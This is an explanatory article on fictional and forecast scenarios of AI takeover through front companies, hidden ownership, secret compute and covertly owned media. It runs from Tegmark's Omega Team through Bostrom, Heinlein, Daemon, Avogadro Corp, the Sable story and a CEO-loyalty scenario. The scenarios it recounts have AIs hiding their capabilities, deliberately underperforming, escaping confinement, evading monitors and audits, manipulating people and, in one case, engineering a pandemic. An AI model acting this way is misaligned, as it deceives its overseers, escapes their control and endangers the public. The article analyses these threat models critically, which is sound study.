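# Scenarios of a secret AI project gaining power through front companies

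## What is a secret AI project that grows through front companies?

A secret AI project is a group of people, or an artificial intelligence (AI) acting for itself, that secretly has a much stronger AI than the public knows of. Several novels, popular books and forecasts imagine such a project using its AI to gain power. The AI earns money, and the project uses it to buy firms, newspapers and computers through front companies, so that outsiders don't connect the purchases with the project. The best-known version is Max Tegmark's 2017 story of the Omega Team, excerpted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*.

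The power in these scenarios is economic and political. The project has no army, and its only advantage at the start may be the AI, so it has to get everything else by trade and persuasion. That makes the idea easier to examine than most speculation about advanced AI, because people have hidden the ownership of companies, made fortunes by trading, kept large secrets and bought newspapers before, and there is a record of how well they succeeded.

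### The terms

The project starts with a capability lead, which is how far its AI is ahead of the next best, measured in ability or in months. If one laboratory's AI can do something in January that its closest rival's can't do until July, the lead is six months. Covert conversion means turning that lead into money, ownership or influence while keeping the source hidden.

A secret AI project that grows through front companies is like a gambler who has found a way to predict horse races. Instead of selling the method, she bets through a dozen friends so that no bookmaker traces the winnings to one person. Before long, the bookmakers shorten the odds and close the accounts that win too often. This limit is called market capacity, which is how much one seller or trader can earn in a market before prices move against it or others notice. Her secret also depends on what her friends know. Only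 those who know about the method are insiders, while the others place the bets and think she is lucky. In a secret AI project, the insiders are the people who know that the hidden AI exists. Staff of its front companies might work there for years without knowing.

The vocabulary of hidden ownership comes from the fight against money laundering. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) is a joint report by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards for governments, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units. It defines a shell company as one with no staff, no business of its own and no significant assets. Such a company may be little more than a registration certificate, a postal address and a bank account. A front company does real business, like a bakery that sells bread every morning while its hidden owner uses it to buy up the rest of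 the street. The report's definition ties front companies to illicit finance. The AI scenario needs a slightly wider definition, a firm with real business that hides who controls it or what it is for, because the project might earn its money lawfully and still want to conceal where the money goes.

The beneficial owner of a company is the person who actually owns or controls it, whatever name is on the register. If a man runs a car wash and keeps the profits but has put the business in his sister's name, he is the beneficial owner and she is a nominee, a person who holds shares or a directorship for someone else. FATF agreed in 2022 that countries must give their authorities access to accurate information about beneficial owners, and its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) is meant to help them do so. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Financial crime watchdog calls for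 countries to come clean on shell companies* (2025), FATF's head has called shell companies the "getaway car" for criminals.

The FATF–Egmont Group study examined 106 cases of concealed ownership. Shell companies were a key feature, and front companies appeared less often. A large majority of cases involved nominees, often informal "straw men" such as spouses, children or business associates. Most schemes also used professionals such as lawyers or company-formation agents. The analysts judged about half of those professionals complicit, so many helped without understanding the scheme. Front companies may be scarce in these cases because criminals seldom use them or because investigators seldom catch them, since the study could include only schemes that somebody had discovered.

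The last everyday term is compute, which means the chips and machine time that a developer uses to train and run AI. An AI project needs compute the way a haulage firm needs lorries and diesel.

### Three cases that are easy to confuse

In Tegmark's story, a small team of people keeps a very strong AI secret and decides how to use it as a tool. The outcome for everyone else depends on what those people want and whether they stay in control of the AI.

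A well-known company may hide only how strong its AI is, so outsiders underestimate its best system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) notes that a developer can be open to different degrees about its code, science, data, safety techniques, goals and capabilities. A company can therefore publish research every month while keeping quiet about what its newest model can do. Bostrom added that even a brief period of exclusive knowledge can be profitable, since whoever first learns that a technology that will move markets has become feasible can trade on that knowledge.

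Something close to this was happening in late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios based on more than two dozen sources, reported that the two leading AI developers had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

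The secrecy was only partial, though. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years, so the public knew there was a gap but not how large it was. The companies held their models back for safety, and Mills reported no hidden ownership. A gap between a firm's private and public models also doesn't mean the firm is ahead of its competitors. Two companies had such models at once, and neither was necessarily far ahead of the other. Still, an AI much stronger than anything on sale is no longer just an assumption made in novels.

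The third possibility is an AI that acts for itself, pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It conceals its abilities from them as well as from everyone else, so there may be no insiders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists AI takeover by a misaligned system and human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence" as separate risks. The difference matters to an investigator because a human project's companies have a person behind them, while tracing an AI's companies might lead only to a nominee who has never met the client and does not know that the client is software.

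Real cases could fall between these categories. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* includes among its risk factors AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect. An executive might command an AI that all their colleagues believe is working for the company, which would amount to a one-person secret project inside a famous firm. The paper is about seizing power by coup, not buying it, but the likely culprits it lists are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. These people already have access to the strongest systems, unlike an unknown team in a rented office.

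### Why the idea arose

The idea goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician Irving Good argued, in a passage that Tegmark's story quotes, that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any very fast AI progress that follows once AI does most of the work of improving AI. If progress can accelerate like that, a project with a modest lead might have an enormous one within months, before its rivals understand what happened.

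In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expected states to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to such a takeoff, and he thought a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign one. A group that wants to stay in charge of its AI therefore has a motive to hide it from governments. But a hidden group still needs money and machines, and it can hardly ask investors for billions without telling them why. In these scenarios, the group earns the money through front companies instead.

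### Bostrom on small and secret projects

Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the closest thing the scenario has to a theoretical foundation. It examines whether a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014) summarised the chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*, and three of its points bear directly on secret projects.

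A secret AI project might be small. Other routes to superhuman intelligence, such as copying a human brain into software, would take many specialists and a great deal of equipment. It was harder to judge what AI would take. If it required a huge number of hand-tuned parts, only a large organisation could build it. If it depended on getting a few basic principles right, a small team or even an individual might add the last missing idea to decades of other people's work. Open publication makes a small team more likely to succeed, because it leaves less for the last contributor to work out.

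Bostrom also distinguished the people who build a system from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators. The scientists and engineers answered to the army, the army to the government, and the government in the end to the American electorate, a group far larger than the workforce. In a secret AI project, the controlling group would instead be much smaller than the workforce, with perhaps thousands of people at work and a handful making the decisions. Grace noted that different people can also control the project and the AI itself, for example when a developer sells versions of its AI to many organisations, each with its own goals.

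Large projects are easy to monitor, and a government that cares only about the front-runner can concentrate on the few with the most funding. Governments can also trace able researchers through their papers, conference talks, degrees and correspondence. A small project that was secret from the start is much harder to trace. Bostrom suggested that such a project could pose as an ordinary software business, and that only a careful reading of its code would reveal its real purpose. Few experts could do that reading, so the authorities could examine only a few suspects that closely. They might also fail to look, out of bureaucratic rigidity or because industry and academics had persuaded them that there was nothing to find.

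The point about control has held up, but the point about monitoring rested partly on Bostrom's remark that AI research needs only a personal computer. That was fair enough for theoretical work in 2014, but it is badly wrong about training a leading model today. Bostrom also thought a breakthrough was most likely to go completely unnoticed if it came before the subject was prominent, and by 2026 the heads of the main AI companies were discussing the dangers in public. Bostrom's front company hides research and does not have to earn billions or own a television network. A business that does those things attracts attention that a dull software firm would not. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in the same reading group that new technologies usually spread before a small group can gain so much from them.

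### Covert preparation

In the following chapter, Bostrom describes how an AI acting for itself might take over. Grace's next summary, *Superintelligence 8*, lists six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI has one of these superpowers only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Economic productivity is the superpower that generates wealth, which buys influence, services and more hardware.

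The takeover has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed" AI that can help improve itself. In the second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and an intelligence explosion follows. In the third, covert preparation, it works out a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and pretends to be cooperative. It may escape its developers' computers, earn money legally or illegally, and pay or persuade people to act for it in the physical world. The fourth, overt implementation, starts when the AI is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy.

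In the front-company scenario, covert preparation takes up most of the story. Bostrom gave this route less weight. He allowed that an AI might gain power by manipulating markets, politics and the flow of information, but thought this could be needlessly slow for a system able to invent decisive new technology. The commercial route therefore matters most if the AI is very good at business and persuasion but far from able to invent such technology, or if the people in charge refuse to let it do anything more drastic.

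The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that greater intelligence leads to power at all. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's position relative to humans to a human's relative to a mouse. In a review that Grace quotes, Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the position of an elephant, which has a much bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't dominate mice. A secret project would test this fairly directly, because it has to use its intelligence to get money and votes from people who are free to refuse.

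Human conspirators could also turn on one another, a problem that a single AI would not have. Bostrom imagined a hundred people in a position to seize power. Sixty of them could shut out the other forty, but then thirty-five of the sixty could shut out the other twenty-five, and so on. Each member has reason to fear the next coup, and therefore to keep to the rules. That fear might also give members a reason to tell outsiders about the project.

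### The chain of steps

Put in order, the scenario comes to five steps:

1. Earn money with the AI, in amounts that matter, without using up the market capacity or drawing notice.
2. Own firms through nominees, shell companies and front companies without anyone recognising the beneficial owner.
3. Obtain enough compute to keep the AI running and improving.
4. Keep the insiders quiet for as long as the plan takes.
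5. Sway public opinion or elections through media that the project secretly owns.

Not every version relies on all five. A project whose only goal is wealth can skip the fifth. A well-known AI company already operates its compute openly, but it has a large staff, some of whom know roughly what its best models can do. An AI acting for itself may have no insiders to worry about, but it must find humans to sign for everything.

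Each version of the plan needs all of its steps to work, so its overall chance of success can be much lower than the chance of any single step. As a hypothetical example, if each of the five steps has a 70 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan succeeds about 17 percent of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). Without the media step, the figure is 24 percent. At 90 percent a step, the full plan works 59 percent of the time. A sufficiently capable AI might raise the odds of every step at once, which would make the plan more likely to succeed than separate doubts about each step would suggest.

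Success at one step can also make another harder. A reader of Grace's post, writing as TRIZ-Ingenieur, imagined a hedge fund that secretly builds a self-improving AI to trade with. The fund outperforms all other traders, who immediately notice and call in investigators.

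## What happens in Max Tegmark's story of the Omega Team?

Tegmark (2017) tells the story of the Omegas in the prelude to *Life 3.0*, a non-fiction book about the future of AI. He is a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the long-term effects of technology. In the story, the Omegas consider getting rich on the stock market but decide against it.

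The Omegas are a research team inside an ordinary technology company. The rest of the company makes money by selling narrow AI, software that does one kind of task. Colleagues think of the team as likeable dreamers who are decades away from general AI, and the Omegas encourage this belief because they are very close. Their employer and this reputation give them cover before they set up any front companies. Their chief executive picked them for idealism as well as talent. He has warned them that a powerful government might resort to kidnapping to stop the plan or steal the code. They go ahead because they think someone less idealistic will otherwise build general AI first.

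### The launch

Their AI, Prometheus, is bad at many things, including social skills, but the team has made it extraordinarily good at programming AI systems. It runs on a custom-built cluster with a local copy of much of the web and no internet connection. The Omegas start it at 9 a.m. on a Friday, after telling their families they are away on a company retreat. Prometheus is slightly worse than they are at designing AI but vastly faster. It finishes its first redesign of itself by 10 a.m., and at 2 p.m. version 5.0 astonishes them. By nightfall they have version 10.0 and start using it to earn money.

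The Omegas begin with Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, such as transcribing a recording or labelling a picture, without meeting the customer. Prometheus can do about half of the task categories acceptably well, and for each of these it writes a small program that does only that kind of task. The Omegas run the programs on computers rented from Amazon's cloud division and earn more than two dollars on MTurk for every dollar of rent. The programs use thousands of accounts that the Omegas opened over the previous months in the names of invented people.

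Customers pay after about eight hours. The Omegas spend the payments on more computer time, so their money doubles every eight hours. Tegmark gives the return as 9 percent an hour, or eightfold a day. These figures are consistent, since 1.09 to the eighth power is 1.99 and 1.09 to the twenty-fourth is 7.9.

Tegmark doesn't say how much money the team started with, but it need not have been much. By Sunday they are making $1 million a day. If each dollar earns another dollar three times a day, they need about $333,000 in circulation. Friday night to Sunday morning leaves time for four or five doublings, so $10,000 to $20,000 would have been enough to start. A corporate research team could probably spend that without anyone asking why.

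The growth then stops because the Omegas begin to run out of tasks and can't earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention. They have reached the limit of the market's capacity. Growing eightfold each day for another week would have turned $333,000 into roughly $700 billion, so they were bound to hit a ceiling soon, and $1 million a day is already a lot for a marketplace that Tegmark describes as having tens of thousands of workers. It is still enough to fund the next step without asking their own chief financial officer for cash.

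### Why not shares or computer games?

The Omegas first think of making more money by trading shares, but new rules on derivatives, introduced after a fictional crash the year before, limit what they can do. They also expect to earn far more by selling their own products than by investing in other people's companies. They see an exception if Prometheus hacks into companies for inside information and they then buy call options, contracts that pay off when a share price rises, but they decide that the profit isn't worth the attention. The version in Nautilus leaves this exception out.

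The Omegas think computer games are a much better option. *Skyrim* grossed over $400 million in its first week in 2011. The Omegas believe Prometheus could make something equally addictive in a day with $1 million of computing, and then pose as human fans to praise it online. If the game brought in $250 million in a week, they would have doubled their money about eight times in eight days, since eight doublings turn $1 million into $256 million. With several new games a day, they expect to reach $10 billion before long.

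A cybersecurity specialist on the team talks the Omegas out of making computer games, because a game might let Prometheus escape. They don't know what goals it will have after rewriting itself so many times, so they keep it confined. Even the small MTurk programs run inside a virtual machine called Pandora's Box, a program that simulates a computer with no keyboard, screen or internet connection. For a transcription job, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out. The Omegas then erase the box's memory and reinstall the MTurk program, so it can't learn from one job to the next.

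A game can't run in such a box because it needs full use of the player's hardware. A curious player might also take the code apart, find the box and wonder what was in it. The same problems rule out most other software, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so at this stage the Omegas' distrust of their own AI costs them more than any regulator does.

### The animation company

The Omegas look for products that are valuable, purely digital and easy for a person to understand, and they choose films. Prometheus is bad at films at first, but by Sunday morning it can go through a two-hour film, its reviews and any book it was based on in about a minute. After a few hundred films, it predicts quite well what critics will think. Its first production is an animated comedy in the style of Disney's *Frozen*, which uses up most of the day's $1 million. The Omegas watch it over beers on Sunday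 night, and a few of them cry at the end.

Their streaming site opens the following Friday with three series of three episodes each. The first episode of a series is free and the others cost 49 cents each. Within a month the site has dozens of series in all the major languages, with matching mouth movements and hand gestures, and it takes in $10 million a day. It overtakes Netflix within two months, and after three it makes over $100 million a day, which puts it among the world's largest media companies.

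At 49 cents each, $100 million a day means just over 200 million paid episodes every day, or more once the discounts for whole series count. That is a very large audience for a company nobody had heard of three months earlier. Still, the growth is much slower than it was on MTurk:

| Stage | Figures in the story | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| MTurk | 9 percent an hour | 8 hours |
| Games (planned only) | $1 million to $250 million in eight days | 1 day |
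| Animation, first to third month | $10 million to $100 million a day | 18 days |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the Omegas double their capital in the first two and their daily revenue in the third. But even in Tegmark's fiction, growth slows a lot once the project depends on human customers hearing about a product and choosing to pay for it.

### How the Omegas stay hidden

The media company has no public link to the Omegas. Its cover story is that it buys most of its content from independent film producers, typically high-tech startups in poor regions. These suppliers are fake, and the Omegas place them in towns such as Tiruchchirappalli, in southern India, and Yakutsk, in Siberia, where few journalists will bother to go. The Omegas hire people there only for marketing and administration, and these employees tell anyone who asks that the production team is somewhere else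 and isn't giving interviews at the moment.

A flood of films from unknown studios would normally look odd, but the company's slogan, "Channeling the world's creative talent", makes it look like the business model. Tegmark calls the Omegas' firms shell companies, though many are front companies.

Prometheus soon learns to make simulated actors that nobody could tell from real people, but the Omegas stick to animation so that viewers won't ask who the actors are. When the site's success leads people to speculate about strong AI anyway, the Omegas open a stylish office in Manhattan and hire spokespeople to repeat the cover story. They also pay human screenwriters around the world to develop new series. None of these people knows about Prometheus. With so many subcontractors in so many countries, most employees assume that people elsewhere do most of the work.

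Renting ever more cloud computing would also look suspicious, so the Omegas hire engineers to build huge data centres around the world, each owned by a shell company with no visible connection to the others. Local people hear that these are "green data centers", which is partly true because they run largely on solar power. The staff think they operate a commercial cloud service like Amazon's. They don't know what the machines compute, only that all sales are handled remotely.

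The research laboratories work in much the same way. Prometheus writes reports on new physical effects and manufacturing methods, and the Omegas give them to scientists at several sites, presenting them as the work of colleagues at other sites. The scientists test the ideas and learn to build the devices. Within two years, the laboratories are producing better computer hardware than anyone has seen, which the Omegas use only to upgrade Prometheus.

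Other inventions do go on sale. Prometheus files patents through proxies, and apparently separate companies launch the products, including a South Korean battery that charges in under a minute, a Finnish solar panel with twice the efficiency of its best competitors, and a German wire that superconducts at room temperature. Lawyers have placed a series of intermediaries between each company and the Omegas. Most of the new companies stay off the stock market, on the grounds that profit-seeking shareholders would block their spending on community projects.

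Hardly anyone at these companies has to lie to keep the secret. The data-centre technician and the screenwriter could both tell a reporter exactly what they believe without revealing it. But the lawyers presumably know that one client is behind all the companies, even if they have never heard of Prometheus, and Tegmark doesn't explain why none of them talks.

### From business to politics

Robots from the new companies gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, farming and several other industries. The companies then hire many of the people who lost their jobs to run schools, care for the elderly or build parks. Local politicians receive generous donations and get to share the credit.

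Within a year of the launch, the Omegas add free news channels that carry no advertising and lose money on purpose. The channels pay journalists very well and cover local news unusually thoroughly. They also offer the public money for stories and are often first with the news, though Prometheus, which monitors the internet, finds many of the stories that the channels credit to citizen journalists. In a politically divided country, the Omegas run a separate channel for each side under different apparent owners. Where they can, they use proxies to buy the most influential existing channels. They comply with censors when they have to, and Prometheus advises them on whom to bribe.

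For about two years the Omegas aim only to win trust, and then they start to persuade. Their channels tone down hostility between old enemies and report on people who profit from conflict. Films and documentaries dwell on the danger of nuclear war, and popular drama series begin to include sympathetic characters from a rival country. Free online courses, tailored to each student, include what Tegmark calls "persuasion sequences", in which each video shifts the viewer's opinion a little and makes them want to watch the next.

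Support grows for a programme with seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government social services, military spending cuts, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Its purpose is to weaken everyone who held power before, though it reads like a mixture of left and right. The five policies from tax cuts to open borders shrink the state. Democracy helps whoever can best influence voters, and socially responsible companies take over the services that governments give up.

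Most voters are better off, so they have good reason to be pleased. Tegmark points out that the poorest half of humanity had been earning only about 4 percent of the world's income. Giving them another 4 percent would therefore double their income, and a business empire that dominates every industry could afford to do so.

Parties that adopt the slogans win by landslides with candidates Prometheus has picked. The Omegas' companies set up a charity, the Humanitarian Alliance, to coordinate their community projects. Its budget eventually dwarfs those of all governments combined, many people feel more loyal to it than to their own country, and it becomes a world government in all but name. A few dictators refuse to be bought, and the Omegas remove them through coups and mass uprisings, so the takeover relies mostly, but not entirely, on trade and persuasion. Tegmark ends the story with a single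 power in charge of the planet and doesn't reveal what that power intends to do.

### What outsiders notice

The Omegas do not escape notice. People suspect strong AI within months of the animation site's launch, and Tegmark calls the disinformation campaign that follows only "fairly successful". Investment firms find that once-profitable trading algorithms now do worse than a simple index fund, as if someone were always outsmarting them. This suggests that the Omegas went into share trading after all, though Tegmark never confirms it. Political commentators notice that the new channels lean towards the centre, and later that the same seven slogans are gaining support. Rival networks sell their news channels to consortiums that, in Tegmark's words, "later turned out to be controlled by the Omegas", so at least some of the ownership seems to become known eventually.

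Nobody puts these clues together in time. Tegmark explains that events move too fast for opponents to organise, and that those opponents want different things. The right likes the tax cuts but sees them help its high-tech competitors. The left dislikes the service cuts but can't deny that services have improved. Old industries compete with one another for bailouts. This explanation is believable for politicians, who would have to agree on a response, but less convincing for a single curious investigator, who would only have to compare a list of failed trading strategies with a list of remarkable new companies.

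### What Tegmark uses the story for

Tegmark told the podcast Ask A Biologist, in its episode *Life 3.0*, that he wrote the story before the rest of the book. He meant it for chapter 4, but his editor suggested moving it to the front. He wanted to show that intelligence gives its owner enormous power even without a robot body, because he thought people were too "hung up about robots". He left the ending open so that readers would ask whether they wanted any of this to happen and how they would like it to end. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Life 3.0* (2017), he argued that the choice of goals for very powerful AI "can't just be left to tech nerds like myself". Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, a review of the book, called the tale "Asimov-esque" and also read it as an invitation to judge how plausible it is.

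The story is fiction for discussion, not a forecast. In a footnote, Tegmark explains that he assumed the economy and technology of 2017 for simplicity, although most researchers then thought human-level AI was at least decades away. He expected the plan to get easier as people became able to order more services online with no questions asked. In chapter 4 he asks readers to take his scenarios "with a grain of salt". He thinks the fastest and most dramatic ones are worth studying even if they aren't the most likely, because anyone who can't show that they are extremely unlikely should prepare for them.

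Tegmark then questions his own plot. The chief executive might have wanted to be a dictator all along, or started to once he had the power. Armed federal agents might raid the company and take Prometheus for the government, because such a large project would be hard to hide from state surveillance even in 2017. The raiders might also be working for a foreign country or a competitor and only claim to be federal agents.

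Tegmark thinks it highly likely that Prometheus would escape. In one version, it imitates the dead wife of Steve, a junior Omega who works the night shift, and persuades him to connect her old laptop. In another, it uses the films, which the Omegas chose because they seemed safe. It hides a puzzle in the closing credits of one, and a viewer who solves it for prize money ends up running the program that lets Prometheus out.

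Once free, Prometheus builds the same kind of business empire, but faster. It makes its first million on MTurk in a day and then sells the computer games that the Omegas were afraid of. It hires human spokespeople for its front companies, and they don't realise that nearly everyone they meet in video interviews and board meetings is a simulation. It needs far fewer lawyers because it drafts almost all the legal documents itself.

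The economic assumptions get less space but matter more to the original plan. Prometheus could improve quickly because the Omegas already had far more hardware than their early software could use well, and better software alone was enough for many rounds of improvement. If each round had needed new chips, it might have taken months or years. The AI also had to be cheap to run. Tegmark notes that if an hour of human-level work had cost $1 million in computing, hiring people would have remained the better way to improve the AI.

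Above all, the Omegas had no competition. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson saw little reason to expect that one small team would find such a powerful AI design and keep it secret. Tegmark notes that the Omegas' quick profits depended on their monopoly. If other companies had had software that could do MTurk tasks, they would have driven the price of those tasks down to almost nothing, and the Omegas would never have made their first million.

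## How do other stories and forecasts describe hidden growth?

The Omegas need front companies because they begin with almost nothing except their AI. In other scenarios, the AI already runs a whole colony's telephones, works inside a rich company, or serves a famous chief executive, so it can grow with few front companies or none.

### Owners who do not exist

Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) is set in a lunar penal colony in 2075. One master computer runs most of the colony's machinery, because a single large computer is cheaper than several small ones. Mannie, a computer technician, discovers that it has become self-aware and names it Mike. Mannie and two political activists plan a revolution against the authority that governs the Moon for Earth. Mike calculates that if the colony keeps shipping grain to Earth, it will have food riots in seven years and cannibalism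 in nine. He estimates the rebels' chance of success at one in seven.

Shmoop's *The Moon is a Harsh Mistress Chapter 9 Summary* describes how Mike, a computer, funds a revolution by fraud. A "pyramided swindle" skims off money, which Mike launders into LuNoHo, a new shell company that exists only on the books. The rebels also build a secret catapult and hide it in plain sight on the Moon's surface.

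The secret becomes harder to keep as the movement grows. The rebels need a chairman who doesn't seem to be a computer, so Mike invents a man called Adam Selene. When more party members have to contact Selene, Mike gives him a face, an office and a secretary named Ursula, all of which appear only on a screen. Mike also pretends to fall ill about once a month so that Mannie has a reason to visit him.

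After soldiers from Earth commit a rape and two murders, riots break out before the rebels are ready. The rebels seize power, and Mike buys them time by impersonating the colony's governor in messages to Earth. He later stages a hero's death for Selene, so the colonists never learn that their chairman didn't exist. The Moon wins its independence, but an attack from Earth disconnects Mike, and when Mannie tries to reach him afterwards, he finds only an ordinary computer.

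The critic Algis Budrys suggested in 1966 that Mike might have been manipulating the humans all along to improve his own situation, which would explain why he stops talking to them once the revolution has succeeded. On this reading, the three rebels are unknowingly acting as his nominees.

The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) uses the same trick with a businessman. Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire programmer, has built a program called the Machine for the US government. He makes it delete its memories each midnight because he wants a machine, not a person, to protect the world. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the Machine gets around this by becoming an employer. Under the name Ernest Thornhill, it opens a bank account with one penny in November 2012 and has $20 million within 24 hours. It sets up a data-entry firm, prints out its memories before midnight and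 has the staff type them back in the next day. It also buys several payphone companies in upstate New York.

The data-entry firm is almost a pure front company. Its employees do real typing, and none of them needs to know what the pages are for. The money is harder to believe. Turning a penny into $20 million in a day takes about 31 doublings, or one every 46 minutes, compared with one every eight hours for the Omegas' money. A second day at that pace would have given Thornhill $40 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth in the world, so the growth has to stop almost as soon as there is enough money for the plot.

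No accountant or regulator catches Thornhill. Finch learns of the whole operation when a computer virus threatens to wipe the Machine and the Machine sends him Thornhill's Social Security number. The Machine later moves itself to a new location, and Finch guesses that it had prepared by creating another company, Thornhill Utilities, which supplied equipment to utilities.

A human owner who wants to stay hidden can put a company in a relative's name, but an AI has no relatives, and it can't sign a lease or shake hands. Selene and Thornhill solve this problem, but both inventions work only as long as everyone accepts a voice, a picture or a piece of paper. One person who insisted on meeting the chairman in his office could have ended either scheme.

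### Companies that already exist

An AI that takes over existing companies doesn't need to invent an owner for them. In Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006), the games programmer Matthew Sobol dies of brain cancer, and his published obituary activates a program he left behind. The program, known as the Daemon, runs on many computers. It secretly takes over hundreds of companies and uses their money and computing power to recruit people and build machines.

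The Daemon has no body, so it recruits people to act for it. They include an identity thief it tests with a hidden level in one of Sobol's games, a convict it helps out of prison, and a reporter who has just lost her job and spreads its propaganda. The companies keep their names, customers and registered owners, so they are not shells or fronts in the usual sense, and a search of the company register would find nothing wrong.

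The Daemon nearly exposes itself at the start by killing two programmers who unknowingly helped to write it. A detective, Peter Sebeck, investigates the first death, and the FBI gets involved because both men are connected to Sobol's company. The Daemon then frames Sebeck by making the affair look like a hoax he invented to steal millions. The US government knows this is false but convicts him anyway, keeping the Daemon secret to protect the companies whose systems it has infected.

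Sebeck survives because the Daemon fakes his execution, and at the end it sends him to prove that humanity deserves to be free of it. In the sequel, *Freedom™* (2010), many companies have surrendered to the Daemon out of fear or adopted its way of running things. By then it depends more on threats and loyal followers than on secrecy.

William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011) involves only one company. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014) describes Avogadro as an internet search company that earns its money from advertising and also offers email, maps and a mobile phone operating system. David Ryan, a senior developer there, runs a project that uses a program called ELOPe to improve the language of people's emails. When the company is about to cancel the project, he hides an instruction in the software and accidentally creates an AI that pursues its own agenda.

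At first the team is delighted, because the project suddenly gets extra servers and programmers. Then they realise that the AI, ELOPe, is manipulating them. In the synopsis at the bookseller Powell's, it redirects the company's funds, moves staff between jobs and arms itself. The company already has plenty of money and employees who do what it tells them, so ELOPe doesn't need to earn anything or invent a rich businessman.

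ELOPe's method also avoids most of the outsiders who might notice the Omegas. When a large company moves money from one department to another, there is no sale or new customer for competitors to notice. An internal auditor or the manager whose budget has shrunk might still notice the change. An AI that grows this way is also limited to what its host can spend before the accounts look wrong.

### Sable

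*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a non-fiction book that argues that AI far smarter than humans would kill everyone. The middle part tells the story of an AI called Sable. A company named Galvanic tests Sable overnight on hard mathematical problems, using 200,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs. According to SuperSummary, Sable decides during the night that it could achieve more without Galvanic's restrictions.

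Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems it is given, but doesn't because a proof would attract too much attention, according to a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It solves a few lesser problems instead, which pleases the engineers. By contrast, Mills reported for Axios that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to present a proof. Showing off such results can help a company attract customers and investors, an advantage that a hidden AI has to give up.

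Galvanic sells Sable to large corporations, and the copies they use begin to coordinate in secret. Sable steals a copy of itself and obtains 2,000 GPUs of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways it could pay for them, including cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud and blackmail, or it might divert machines from existing data centres. The 2,000 GPUs are only a hundredth of the hardware in the overnight test, but no human is watching them.

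Over the next two months, copies of a smaller public version, Sable-mini, run scams and earn honest money as remote freelancers, using generated video to get through job interviews. They befriend lonely people, and human proxies maintain social media accounts for them. Another intermediary looks after a group of advanced robots in a barn. Sable can do all this without owning a conglomerate, but it needs many people who each do one small task.

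Galvanic's alarms should detect an AI planning to escape, but they fail because Sable has begun to think in a way they weren't built to recognise. After that, the main danger to Sable comes from competitors. It sabotages rival AI companies, but it can't reach some military laboratories whose networks have no outside connection. Sable then engineers a pandemic. Desperate for cures, people devote every GPU in the world to running Sable-mini. This gives Sable, which once had to steal 2,000 chips, access to all of them. Three years after leaving Galvanic, it learns to redesign itself and becomes vastly more intelligent, and humanity dies out.

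### The chief executive's AI

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that ends either with AIs escaping human control or with the US government partly nationalising AI development. The group's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes another possibility, in which the head of the leading AI company, called OpenBrain, becomes the most powerful person in the world. Everyone knows that OpenBrain exists and has the best AI, and only the AI's loyalty is secret.

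The scenario assumes that developers have learned to give AIs the goals they intend, that nobody can confidently check which goals an AI has, that one company in one country has a commanding lead, and that its power-hungry chief executive takes the opportunity when it comes. The AI Futures Project points out that the first two assumptions are in tension, since a developer who can't tell which goals an AI has will have trouble making sure it has the right ones. It also thinks the first may well be false.

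In one scenario, OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI copies in July 2027 that write software better than any human, and its chief executive fears that the government will soon push him aside. In August he secretly has the company's AIs made loyal to him personally, and they pass this loyalty on to their successors. Later that year, the president puts OpenBrain under an oversight committee of officials and company representatives. The chief executive loses his special access and has only one vote among several, but the AI that advises the committee is secretly loyal to him.

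By early 2028 OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals. On the AI's advice, the committee urges the government to combine the country's AI computing in a single project, supposedly to stay ahead of China, and the president does so. The heads of the rival companies come closest to discovering the plot. They distrust OpenBrain's chief, and the government lets their AIs examine his for hidden loyalties. The tests find nothing because OpenBrain's AI is much stronger than the AIs testing it, and officials attribute the remaining suspicions to envy.

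The AI then spreads through the economy, the government and the armed forces. It advises nearly every ambitious person in the country, but gives slightly better advice to the chief executive and his allies, and makes flattering stories about him a little more prominent online. One of his associates wins the presidential election of 2028 and appoints him special adviser. He gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people. The scenario compares him to a shogun, the military ruler who governed Japan while the emperor ruled in name only.

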